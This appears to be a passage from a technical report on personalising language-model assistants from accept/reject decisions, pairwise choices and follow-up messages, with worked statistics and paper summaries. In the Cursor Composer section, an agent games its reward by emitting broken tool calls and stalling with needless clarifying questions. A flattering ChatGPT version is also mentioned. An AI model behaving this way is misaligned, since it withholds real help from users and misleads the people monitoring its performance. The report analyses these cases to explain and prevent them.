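Bayes' rule updates that chance after each decision by asking how much more likely the decision is from one type than from the other. An accept is twice as likely from type A (0.8 / 0.4), so it doubles the odds. A reject is a third as likely from type A (0.2 / 0.6), so it divides the odds by three. If the recruiter accepts her first three short drafts, the odds go from 1:1 to 8:1, and the chance that she is type A is

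$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.4^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.576} = 0.89$$

If she rejects the fourth draft, the odds fall to 8:3, a 73% chance that she is the type who accepts 80% of short drafts. The predicted chance that she accepts the next short draft is then 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.69. Without assuming the two types, the developer would know only that she accepted three of four drafts, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 20% to 99%.

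The starting odds matter a lot with so few decisions. If only one recruiter in ten were type A, the same three accepts would put the chance that this recruiter is type A at 47% instead of 89%.

Random errors slow learning. At a flip rate of 0.2, type A's recorded acceptance rate for short drafts is 68% and type B's is 44%, so three accepts raise the chance that a recruiter is type A to only 79%. Becoming 95% sure of a type A recruiter takes roughly 25 decisions on average with these errors, compared with roughly 9 without them.

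Real recruiters also differ in more than one way. Ten independent yes-or-no tastes would give 1,024 types. Each accept or reject at best halves the possibilities, so the developer would need at least ten well-chosen decisions from a recruiter, even if the recruiter never made a mistake. Many decisions are much less informative. If two types of recruiter each accept half of all long drafts, a decision on a long draft does not change the odds between them.

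### Learning the starting odds from other users

In practice the developer has no list of user types, so the system has to learn from earlier users what new ones are likely to be like. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests how much this helps. Its system is a tutor with six ready-made prompts, each producing a different teaching style, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions. For each question, the system picks two styles, shows an answer in each, and records which one the student prefers. It starts with no data and updates its estimate of how students vary after each student leaves.

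A language model played the students, each described in a short written profile. Two of the researchers checked 204 of its choices, and it agreed with each of them 73–74% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other.

Puech and colleagues measured how far the two displayed answers fell short of the best available. On their scale, showing random pairs scores 0% and always showing the student's two favourites scores 100%. On three groups of 350 new students, the system scored 44–48%, while a version that learned about each student from scratch scored 27–30%. Sharing helped more as more students passed through, reducing the shortfall by 14–16% in the first quarter of each run and by 27–31% in the last quarter.

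Sharing can also do harm. On one group of students, a method that mainly learned what the average student liked scored 23%, while learning about each student separately scored 30%. The first method's estimates for unusual students were probably too close to the average. Puech and colleagues found that the system has to learn both the average and how much students differ from it. When they assumed all students were close to a single type, the shortfall rose by 9–30%.

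They also simulated users who had nothing in common, and sharing information across users made the shortfall 13% larger than learning about each user separately. To prevent this, the system compares after each session how well the two approaches predicted past users' choices, and it uses the shared information only if that predicted better. This check eliminated the harm. A recruiting product could do the same, but a check on average performance can still pass when sharing makes predictions worse for a few unusual recruiters.

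### What can be made specific to one user

The developer also has to decide which part of the system will differ between users. The main options vary in how much data they need and whether the recruiter can see and reverse what the system has learned about her.

| Specific to the user | What it needs | Can she inspect it? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text profile that the model reads with each request | Past decisions or messages to summarise, and a model that makes good use of profiles | Yes, it is ordinary text | Yes, by editing or deleting a line |
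| A choice among ready-made prompts or models | A varied set of options, and enough decisions to choose between them | Partly: she can see which option is in use | Yes, by picking another option |
| A learned user vector | Decisions from many users, labelled by user, and a joint training run | No, the numbers have no separate meanings | Only as a whole, by returning to the generic vector |
| A small add-on set of weights | Usually the most data from her, plus a training run and storage for each user | No | Only as a whole, by removing the add-on |

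#### Text profiles

A profile might record that the recruiter wants messages under 100 words and dislikes exclamation marks. The software adds this text to each request, so the model stays the same for everyone.

A model may need training to make good use of a user's profile. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta project, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise WildChat users' preferences from their conversation histories, then trained one shared model to answer using these profiles. In one version, when a user complained or asked for a change in a follow-up message, the model rewrote its answer accordingly, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. In another, a reward model used the user's profile to rank 64 candidate answers, and training favoured the best over the worst.

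Another language model, OpenAI's o3, compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in later conversations from 100 users. On fit to the user's profile, the untrained model won 38% of comparisons without the profile and 40% with it, so the profile alone made almost no difference. After training on rewrites, the model won 55% without the profile and 63% with it.

However, training without user profiles produced about four-fifths of the improvement in overall quality. Jin and colleagues also trained a model on the same requests with a reward model that had no access to user profiles. When both models were given a profile while answering, the judge's overall win rate was 48% for that model and 53% for the one trained with profiles, compared with 33% for the untrained model.

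The results also depended on using a reward model to discard bad rewrites. Without it, training raised the overall win rate by 2.5 points instead of 23.4. A more varied set of users helped too, as conversations from 1,268 people, most of whom contributed only a few, gave better results than a similar amount of data from ten people. This is encouraging for a recruiting product, because the shared model can learn from many recruiters how to use a profile, and each new recruiter then needs only enough history for a summary.

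Jin and colleagues used real users' messages but had ten other people judge the new answers. The judges preferred the trained models to the untrained one in 73–74% of comparisons. They did not compare training with and without profiles, so their judgements can't show how much of the gain came from personalization.

Learning from follow-up messages also assumes that when a user gives feedback, the next response is on average better for her than the last. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for adapting a frozen model to each user, states this assumption explicitly. The next response may not be better every time, because the model may misunderstand her, she may have moved on to the next part of the task, or her goals may have changed.

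A profile can also consist of scores instead of sentences. *PrefReward* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes each user's writing with 41 labels such as "formal", "concise" and "humor". The software estimates how strongly each label applies to ten of the user's past texts, generates ten candidate outputs, and picks the one whose scores are closest. On a review-writing task, this raised word overlap with the user's real review from 0.314 to 0.316, which is negligible. With a model already trained on the task, overlap rose more, from 0.260 to 0.339, but showing that model some of the user's past texts alone achieved 0.328. The profiles came from what users had written, so the experiment doesn't show whether accepts and rejects could produce one.

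#### Ready-made options

One approach is to choose among ready-made prompts, as with Puech and colleagues' six teaching styles. The recruiter's assistant could similarly offer brief, warm and detailed styles, and learn which she prefers for each kind of candidate. With so few options, the assistant can learn a lot from a handful of decisions, but it can never fit her better than the best option on the list.

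The options can also be different models. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) describes a system that learns from pairwise choices which model suits a user, and lets her add a short remark such as "I need a cheap model". A second language model then identifies the models that match the remark, and the system tries those more often. One such remark can replace many decisions, because her choices between texts might never show that she cares about price.

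#### User vectors

A user vector is a list of numbers that the model reads along with the request. In the version by Li and colleagues, the vector takes up the space of ten tokens at the start of the request, and training adjusts its numbers together with the model's own weights. Each user's vector is either the sum of a shared generic part and a personal offset, or a weighted mixture of a small number of shared vectors, such as 10 or 100. With the mixture, the system only has to learn the weights for each user.

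Li and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They altered the preference data so that three of ten people always preferred the shorter of two summaries and the other seven always preferred the longer. The model learned this difference without being given a description of it, and wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. They count this as a success, because an empty summary is logically the best possible output for someone who always prefers the shorter text. But a recruiter who tends to pick the shorter message doesn't want a blank one, and the model could never learn that from her choices between ordinary messages.

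They also trained on real people's pairwise preferences from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses. GPT-4o then judged the results by playing the part of each person and comparing the personalised model's answers with those of a model that had only a written description of the person. It preferred the personalised answers in 62–66% of 76 cases. In a larger test with 70 people, where the personalised model had the vector but no written description, it preferred them 65% of the time.

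A recruiter who joins after training has no vector of her own, so she starts with the generic one. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) presents a method that infers a probability distribution over her possible vectors from a few of her comparisons, without a new training run. This extends the two-type example to a continuous range of types.

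#### Add-on weights

The most flexible option is to train a small set of extra weights for each user and leave the main model unchanged. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a compact correction to some of the model's large tables of weights. The extra weights can capture habits of phrasing that a profile would miss. With few examples, they can also capture incidental details, such as the names of the three companies she was hiring for that month.

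The simplest way to train an add-on is to have it imitate the user's own texts, but most of what it learns is then common to everybody, such as how to open a message. Ma and colleagues try to isolate what is distinctive about the user with a method called C-BPO, which applies BCO's loss with her texts as positive examples and other people's texts as negative ones. On its own, this comparison teaches the model to avoid good habits that everyone shares, because other people's texts contain plenty that she would also write.

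C-BPO therefore subtracts the shared part. Let $\alpha$ be the estimated share of other people's texts that resemble hers. The loss is

$$L = L^{+}_{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big\{0,\; L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,L^{-}_{\text{own}}\big\}$$

Here $L^{+}_{\text{own}}$ is the average loss from treating her texts as accepted, $L^{-}_{\text{others}}$ is the average loss from treating other people's texts as rejected, and $L^{-}_{\text{own}}$ is the average loss from treating her texts as rejected. The maximum with zero keeps the corrected term from turning negative, as it otherwise can when a flexible model overfits.

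The subtraction works like separating a mixture. Suppose 90% of her messages are short, 66% of her colleagues' messages are short, and $\alpha$, the share of her colleagues' messages that resemble hers, is 0.6. Those messages contribute 0.6 × 90 = 54 of the 66 percentage points. The other 40% contribute the remaining 12, so 30% of them are short. Comparing 90% with 30% shows her taste for short messages much more clearly than comparing 90% with 66%.

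Ma and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including writing headlines, abstracts and product reviews in a particular person's style. On all five, C-BPO matched the person's real text better than simple imitation, and plain BCO matched it less well. For reviews, word overlap was 0.315 with BCO, 0.319 with imitation and 0.353 with C-BPO. When less than half of a user's history was available, adding more of other people's texts than of the user's own made the results worse. The method also needs central access to other users' raw texts, which a recruiting firm may have good reason to refuse.

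C-BPO's negative examples are texts that other people wrote, and nobody rejected them. A recruiter might gladly send a colleague's message, even though C-BPO would treat it as a negative example. The experiments show that differences between users can help train an add-on, but the training data included no accept-or-reject decisions. The recruiter's deleted drafts would be more direct evidence of what she dislikes, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether the same correction helps with those.

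### How many decisions it takes

The most informative estimate comes from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026). They used about 115,000 comparisons from Arena to estimate how tastes vary across the population. Arena is a website where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and pick one, declare a tie or reject both. Most people prefer longer answers, for example, but 9% prefer shorter ones. The average visitor slightly prefers answers with tables, but 42% prefer answers without them.

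Fradkin and colleagues then drew 200 simulated users from the estimated distribution. In each round, a simulated user saw two answers and chose one or rejected both, and the system updated its estimate of the user's tastes with Bayes' rule. To test the estimate, they had the system pick the best of ten models' finished answers to new requests. They measured how much this closed the gap between a system given only the average user's tastes and one given the user's exact tastes. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap, and 40 closed 58%. The system's win rate against always using the best single model was 53% before any feedback, 60% after 40 comparisons, and 65% when given the user's exact tastes.

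The number of decisions needed depends on what the system does with them. Generating ten answers to serve one takes a lot of compute, so Fradkin and colleagues also tried assigning each user a single model in advance. With this method, the win rate was 51% after 10 choices and 53% after 40, and perfect knowledge would have raised it only to 55%.

A text profile did much better. The profile listed each simulated user's strongest tastes as at most four instructions, such as a request for concise answers, and was given to the best single model. When the user's tastes were known exactly, she preferred the result 68% of the time. Tastes learned from 40 choices recovered 63% of that gain. The same answers won only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes, so the improvement was specific to her. However, links accounted for 42% of the improvement, and the estimated tastes count a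 link in an answer's favor whether or not it works. If links were worth nothing, the win rate would be 61%.

This makes a text profile a sensible first choice for the recruiter's assistant, since it is also the easiest option to inspect and undo. But the figures overstate how fast the system learns. The simulated users choose according to the same mathematical model that the system uses to interpret them, and the system starts with the correct distribution of tastes. The simulation also assumes that each user's tastes stay the same between requests. Fradkin and colleagues point out that their data can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's tastes between requests. If much of the variation comes from such changes, a user's history is less useful than they estimate.

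In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar timescale with a different technique. Their method keeps the language model fixed and trains a small reward model for each user. As the language model writes, the reward model scores the likely next tokens and shifts the choice towards those the user should like. In each round, the method generates two answers and the user picks the better one. One answer follows the current estimate of the user's preferences, and the other also favours options whose scores are uncertain. GPT-4o simulated the users, each of whom had one preference: creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 rounds, peaked between 40 and 60, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

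One of Qu and colleagues' tests casts doubt on how much of this rise reflects the user's choices. They reversed a share of the choices at random and trained on the result. The final score was 0.451 with an untrained reward model and 0.656 with no choices reversed. With half of the choices reversed, which leaves almost no information about what the user wants, the score was still 0.610, so about three-quarters of the gain remained. With 90% reversed, the score was 0.493, still above the untrained model's, although a system that learned from the choices should then have moved away from what the user wanted. Perhaps training the reward model at all changes the text in a way that the scoring model rates higher. Whatever the cause, the 20-round figure is weak evidence about how fast a system can learn a real person's taste.

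These experiments also gave mixed results on whether choosing informative outputs to show helps. Qu and colleagues' score rose by 0.13 when the second answer targeted what the reward model was uncertain about, and by 0.06 when the second answer was varied more randomly. Puech and colleagues' system estimates in advance which pair of answers it would learn most from, but this reduced the shortfall by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two apparent favourites, a difference that could be due to chance. With six fixed styles, showing the apparent favourites may already provide enough information.

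#### From comparisons to single decisions

Fradkin et al., Puech et al., and Qu et al. all used simulated users who compared two answers. A recruiter who accepts or rejects one draft at a time gives less information per decision, because the system also has to work out how strict she is.

Suppose a user accepts 80% of short drafts and 50% of long ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she would choose a short draft over a long one 80% of the time. After 40 comparisons, the developer's estimate of that figure would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points, so her preference for short drafts would be clear. After 40 single decisions, 20 on each kind, the estimated 30-point gap between her acceptance rates would be uncertain by about 28 points, so the data would barely show that she has a preference. Comparisons have a smaller advantage if she reads the same number of drafts either way, since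 40 comparisons involve 80 drafts and 80 single decisions would reduce the uncertainty in the gap to about 20 points.

A developer will therefore probably need several times as many single decisions as the comparison studies suggest, and even more if the recruiter makes random errors. At 30 decisions a day, learning a few broad tastes such as length and tone could still take just a week or two. It would take much longer to learn what she prefers for each kind of post, and by then her preferences may have changed.

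Real users may also change their behaviour as they get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used a model that remembered their earlier conversations, some used one that had their survey answers, and some used one with no personalisation. Several changes in how people related to the models came mainly from repeated use, and personalisation contributed little. So if the recruiter accepts more drafts in her second week, she may simply have got used to the assistant. The developer needs a comparison group using an unpersonalised version to tell whether personalisation made a difference.

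### Letting users correct what the system infers

Because a rejection doesn't include a reason, the system can't determine whether the recruiter deleted a long, formal message for its length or its formality. More decisions would eventually settle the question, but asking her is quicker.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to fit a model to one user from few decisions. A language model looks at many pairs of options and writes reasons someone might choose each one. It then groups the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" and "action intensity" for films. The software works out where each option falls on each dimension. Because the dimensions have names, the software can state in words what it concludes from a person's choice, and the person can accept or correct those statements.

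In a test of the method with 899 people, half judged moral dilemmas and the other half chose films. Each person made 20 choices between two options. After each choice, one group saw the three most relevant inferences and could confirm or remove each. Another group could move each inference along a five-step scale, which for films ran from wanting to skip something to loving it. A third group saw no inferences.

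The named dimensions were useful even without corrections. A model that could only learn preferences along them predicted people's other choices better than a model restricted to the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. As with limiting the recruiter to two types, the system learns faster because it has fewer explanations to rule out.

The benefit of corrections on top of this was smaller and less consistent.

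| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. As choices accumulated, the predictions with and without corrections converged. The Bayesian example shows why. Suppose the recruiter confirms the statement "you prefer short messages", and such statements are nine times as likely to come from type A as from type B. Her confirmation multiplies the odds by nine, slightly more than three accepts would. This makes a big difference on her first day but very little after 100 decisions.

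People liked being able to correct the system whether or not it improved the predictions. For films, people who could confirm or remove the system's inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based only on their choices, though it predicted their choices no better. A recruiter may likewise approve of a flattering or plausible description of herself that doesn't match what she does. Wu's experiment, in which people justified choices they had never made, is another reason to be cautious about such descriptions.

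Wojtowicz and colleagues' participants were real people, but they compared films and dilemmas rather than accepting or rejecting a model's drafts. Drafts may be harder to describe with named dimensions. When the researchers applied the method to language models' responses, the dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between options, compared with about 15–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Many differences between two messages may not match any statement the recruiter could confirm.

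The assistant's developer could show the user a short list of inferences after her first ten or twenty decisions and let her delete or change any of them. Her corrections should count as evidence, but later decisions should be able to outweigh them. In the dilemma experiment, predictions were best when the corrections had much less weight than the researchers originally gave them. If she confirms that she likes formal messages and then deletes most of the formal ones, the software can show her the conflict and prompt her to say which she meant.

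## Running the loop and testing each new version

When a developer trains an assistant repeatedly, each version determines what the next one can learn from, because recruiters can only judge the drafts they see. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) points out that logged feedback on generated text is therefore partial, with a reward only for the option the old system chose.

### How a model stops learning about outputs it no longer shows

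Suppose a recruiter would accept 50% of short drafts and 70% of long ones. The assistant first shows her five of each, then always shows the kind with the higher recorded acceptance rate. There is a 9% chance that she accepts at most two of the five long drafts and more of the short ones. The assistant then switches to short drafts, whose recorded rate settles near 50%. The recorded rate for long drafts stays at 40% or less, so the assistant will probably never show another one or collect the data that would correct this unlucky result.

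Regret is the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. In this example, each short draft loses 0.2 acceptances on average, or 1,200 over 6,000 drafts. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) explain in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions if the system always picks the apparent best. If it balances this with trying other options, regret can grow only as fast as the logarithm of that number.

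Language models have a milder form of the same problem, since training lowers the probability of some outputs without removing them. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that training can steer a policy away from rarely tried outputs before anyone knows whether they are good. Their method adds a reward bonus where past data leaves the most uncertainty.

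### On-policy data and exploration

On-policy data, which come from the current version of the model, are valuable because they reflect the faults that version still has. If a recruiter rejected 200 five-paragraph messages last month and the assistant now writes two paragraphs, her old rejections are little help in predicting which two-paragraph messages she would like.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fresh data helps when training a model with 9 billion parameters on pairwise choices. One method collected all its choices on answers from the original model, another switched to answers from an updated model after every 25,600 choices, and a third updated the model after every 64. A fourth also updated the model after every 64 choices, but selected which answers to compare. It generated 16 answers to each request, had 100 small networks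 predict which answer in each pair the user would prefer, and showed the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a text, it would compare "positive" with "Neutral" instead of two ways of writing "positive".

The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the first method's results with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but that is an extrapolation. A large reward model both simulated all the users and scored the results. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model can learn to satisfy one fixed judge that is more consistent than real recruiters.

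Frequent updates can also make training unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Their remedy was to add a small positive constant to every reward. Training more slowly or returning to a version saved before the collapse also worked, but gave worse results.

Exploration means deliberately showing some outputs that the model does not rank highest. Once the assistant has learned that the recruiter prefers long drafts, showing her short ones 10% of the time lowers her acceptance rate from 70% to 68%. At 30 drafts a day, that is about one extra rejection every two days. If the alternative were a style she accepts only 10% of the time, the rate would fall to 64%. Exploring among plausible drafts therefore causes fewer rejections than exploring among random ones.

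The burden of exploration falls on the users who see the exploratory outputs, while everyone whose model learns from the shared data benefits. A developer can spread the burden by rotating exploration among recruiters.

Exploring mainly at the start can also help. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) simulated a health coach that received a small bonus in its first two turns for reducing its uncertainty about which of four types a user belonged to. The share of users' goals it achieved rose from 93.5% to 97%, while the share of its actions that suited the user's type fell from 42% to 41%. But its reported accuracy at identifying the type was below 8% with or without the bonus, so it is doubtful that the gain came from understanding users better.

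Simulated users let a model explore more freely than real users do. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explained that a model in simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and a failure wastes only computing time. A real user gives the model one attempt per request and has to deal with the result. Federico Cassano of Cursor added that a model must already be good before training on real users' feedback starts, because people won't use a bad model enough to provide any.

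### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor has extended the approach behind its autocomplete to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of programmers' interactions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards.
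2. Training adjusts the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs automated tests on the new version, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the version and starts collecting again.

The short cycle keeps the data fully or nearly on-policy. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

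In a randomised test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The response delay also fell by 10.3%, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. The report gives no starting rates or margins of error, but the effects are probably small. If users had sent dissatisfied follow-ups 10% of the time, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%.

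Cursor hasn't published its full reward. Cassano said only that it uses signs that a user was happy or sad about an output. If the reward includes persisting edits and dissatisfied replies, the test shows that training improved the signals it optimized. A separate measure, such as the number of bugs found later, would be needed to show that the code improved too.

#### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that do things like open a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for them.

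Suppose a success earns 0.75 and a failure −0.25, as in Cursor's autocomplete. If Composer has a 10% chance of completing a task, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.15. A broken call that is discarded has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and broken calls become relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they found the problem.

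#### Needless clarifying questions

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful because a programmer's request may be ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through routine monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

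Both problems could occur in the recruiter's assistant. It might produce drafts that fail to load, or keep asking her what tone she wants. Neither gives her anything to accept or reject, so her acceptance rate could rise while she got less help. For each version, the developer should therefore track how many requests lead to a draft and how many records the software discards.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when real people use the model, because they notice when their work doesn't get done. This is plausible for missing code, but less convincing for faults that users overlook or even like. For example, a flattering version of ChatGPT did well in OpenAI's user tests.

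### Learning from the user's next message

A recruiter may reply to a draft with "more formal, please" instead of just deleting it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on such replies directly, without first labelling them as positive or negative. After the user replies, the software gives the same model the original request together with the reply. It then calculates how probable each token of the original response would have been if the model had known what the user was going to say. The training signal for the $i$-th token is

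$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}}$$

where $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the token's probability given only the request and the text before it, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability once the model has also read the reply. A positive value makes the token more probable in future, and a negative value makes it less probable.

Suppose the draft began with "Hey", which had a probability of 20%. With "more formal, please" added to the context, the probability falls to 2%. The signal is log(0.02 / 0.20) = −2.3, so training discourages "Hey" in similar messages. The candidate's surname was 95% probable both times, so its signal is 0. A plain rejection would count against every word in the draft. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own predictions, made with extra information.

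An unrelated reply hardly changes the probabilities, so it has little effect on training. But the method only works if the model can interpret the reply, and a click on "delete" gives it almost nothing to interpret.

#### Changing and accumulating preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested personalisation on simulated users only. In the first experiment, a small model summarised Reddit posts for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, simulated the user and judged the summaries. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's over 85% of the time after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200.

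They then reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, for instance from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly switched to the new style. At 30 a day, 250 interactions take a little over eight working days, so a recruiter who changed her mind would not be stuck with her old style for months.

A further experiment introduced three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The preferences were for no emojis, no filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both the simulated user and the judge. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. However, the three preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a recruiter wants brief messages for engineers and detailed ones for managers.

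The simulated users were also unusually helpful. They were instructed to comment only on how well each response matched their profile, and the judge ignored factual accuracy. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real feedback, counting feedback as fully usable if it was relevant to the response, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Feedback met this standard in 97% of tasks with simulated users and 50% of tasks with real ones. The gap was almost as large when the comparison was limited to similar kinds of task.

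In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that trains a personal assistant on its user's replies while she continues to use it. The model adapted to each user's preferences in about 10 sessions, but these users were simulated too, so the same caution applies.

Li, Pan and colleagues also address how widely a correction should apply. "The salary is wrong" concerns something every good message must get right, so their system trains it into the model's default behaviour. "Use a kitchen analogy" is a preference that may apply only to one request. A second component learns when such a refinement is needed. The system ignores feedback that gives no clear direction. Separating the two kinds of feedback gave better results than training on both in the same way.

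### Testing a new version on old decisions

Before showing a new version to anyone, the developer can estimate its acceptance rate from the existing log. Suppose the old assistant shows short drafts 80% of the time and long ones 20%, and recruiters accept 50% of the short drafts and 70% of the long ones. Its acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 54%. If the new version reverses the shares, its expected rate is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 66%.

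The general method, inverse propensity weighting, gives each logged decision a weight equal to the new version's probability of showing that output divided by the old version's:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for an accept and 0 for a reject. In a log of 1,000 decisions, the calculation would look like this.

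| | Short drafts | Long drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Shown by the old version | 800 | 200 |
| Accepted | 400 | 140 |
| Weight | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 |
| Accepts after weighting | 100 | 560 |

The weighted accepts add up to 660 out of 1,000, or 66%. Most of this estimate depends on only 200 long drafts, so it is uncertain by about 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 points if recruiters had judged 1,000 drafts from the new version. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of decisions reduces the uncertainty to about 5 points.

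The method fails if the old version never showed long drafts, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) describes how standard methods become severely biased when the log has no randomness. Rare outputs also cause problems. If the old version showed long drafts only 1% of the time, each would have a weight of 80, and a single accept would move the estimate by 8 percentage points in a log of 1,000. Developers often cap the weights to prevent this, but a cap introduces bias. With a cap of 50, the expected estimate in this case would be 45% instead of 66%.

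Weights for whole texts are even less stable. If a new version makes every token of a 100-token draft 5% more probable, the whole draft becomes about 130 times as probable. Having a separate component choose the length or tone, recording the probability of that choice, and applying the weights to the choice is more practical. The text generator then has to stay the same in both versions, or users' decisions on the old long drafts may not apply to the new ones.

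Netflix uses such weighting to test systems that choose artwork for films and series. It shows randomly chosen artwork to a small fraction of users and records the exact probability of each choice. In *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*, Kong, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) report that, in their experience, this does more than anything else to make offline estimates agree with live results. However, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that completely even randomisation can produce very inaccurate estimates when the new policy concentrates on a few good options.

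Even with good logs, an offline gain may not carry over to real use. One Netflix model improved the weighted estimate by 2.2% for one artwork format and 1.7% for another, but had no detectable effect on the company's main measure in a live test. The offline test is best for rejecting weak versions before they reach users.

The developer should also calculate the estimate separately for different groups of users, because an average can hide harm to a few people. For example, Ozolcer and Bae applied weighting to 280 rated responses from a health coach that seven students had used. Always using a tool, such as web search, had the highest estimated value on average, but for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, the estimate was lower than for never using one. With seven people in four groups, at least one group had no more than one member, so these figures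 can't establish who benefits from tools.

### Comparing versions with real users

A randomised comparison, or A/B test, assigns the old and new versions by chance and compares the results. It avoids most of the assumptions behind weighting, but it takes many decisions. The number needed for each version is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

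where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. To distinguish 30% from 33%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,800 decisions per version.

A recruiter who makes 30 decisions a day would need about a year to supply the 7,600 decisions for one test. By herself, she could detect only large differences, such as 30% versus 50%, which takes about 90 decisions per version, or six days in total. Most products collect too little data to detect small effects. If 10% of replies to Composer had been dissatisfied, reliably detecting a relative fall of 3.13% would take about 140,000 replies per version.

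Tests of personalisation therefore have to pool results across users, even though each user has a different model. The assistant could switch at random between a recruiter's personalised version and a standard one. If 190 recruiters each judge 20 drafts from each version, the developer has 3,800 decisions per version. The developer can then calculate the difference between versions for each recruiter and average those differences to see whether personalisation helps overall. To find out whether it helps people with unusual tastes, the developer needs enough of them to analyse as a group.

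Assigning each recruiter to a single version takes more data, because one person's decisions resemble each other. If each recruiter makes 100 decisions and 5% of the variation in decisions comes from differences between recruiters, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, to about 22,600 decisions per version.

#### When both versions learn during the test

If both versions keep training on a shared log, the test can favour the wrong one. Suppose version A never explores and version B does. On its own, A might get stuck on short drafts. With a shared log, A can learn from B's exploration that long drafts are better, without having to try drafts that users might reject. A then looks better in the test, although it would do worse if the developer released it to everyone. Li, Wang and Wang prove that this reversal can happen when the worse system explores too little. If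 the worse system explores too much, the test still identifies the better system in the cases they analyse.

They suggest gradually increasing the share of users who get the apparent winner. If overall performance falls as that share rises, the test has probably picked the wrong version. A simpler precaution is to stop both versions from learning during the test, but the test then compares two fixed models rather than two ways of learning.

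#### Testing many versions

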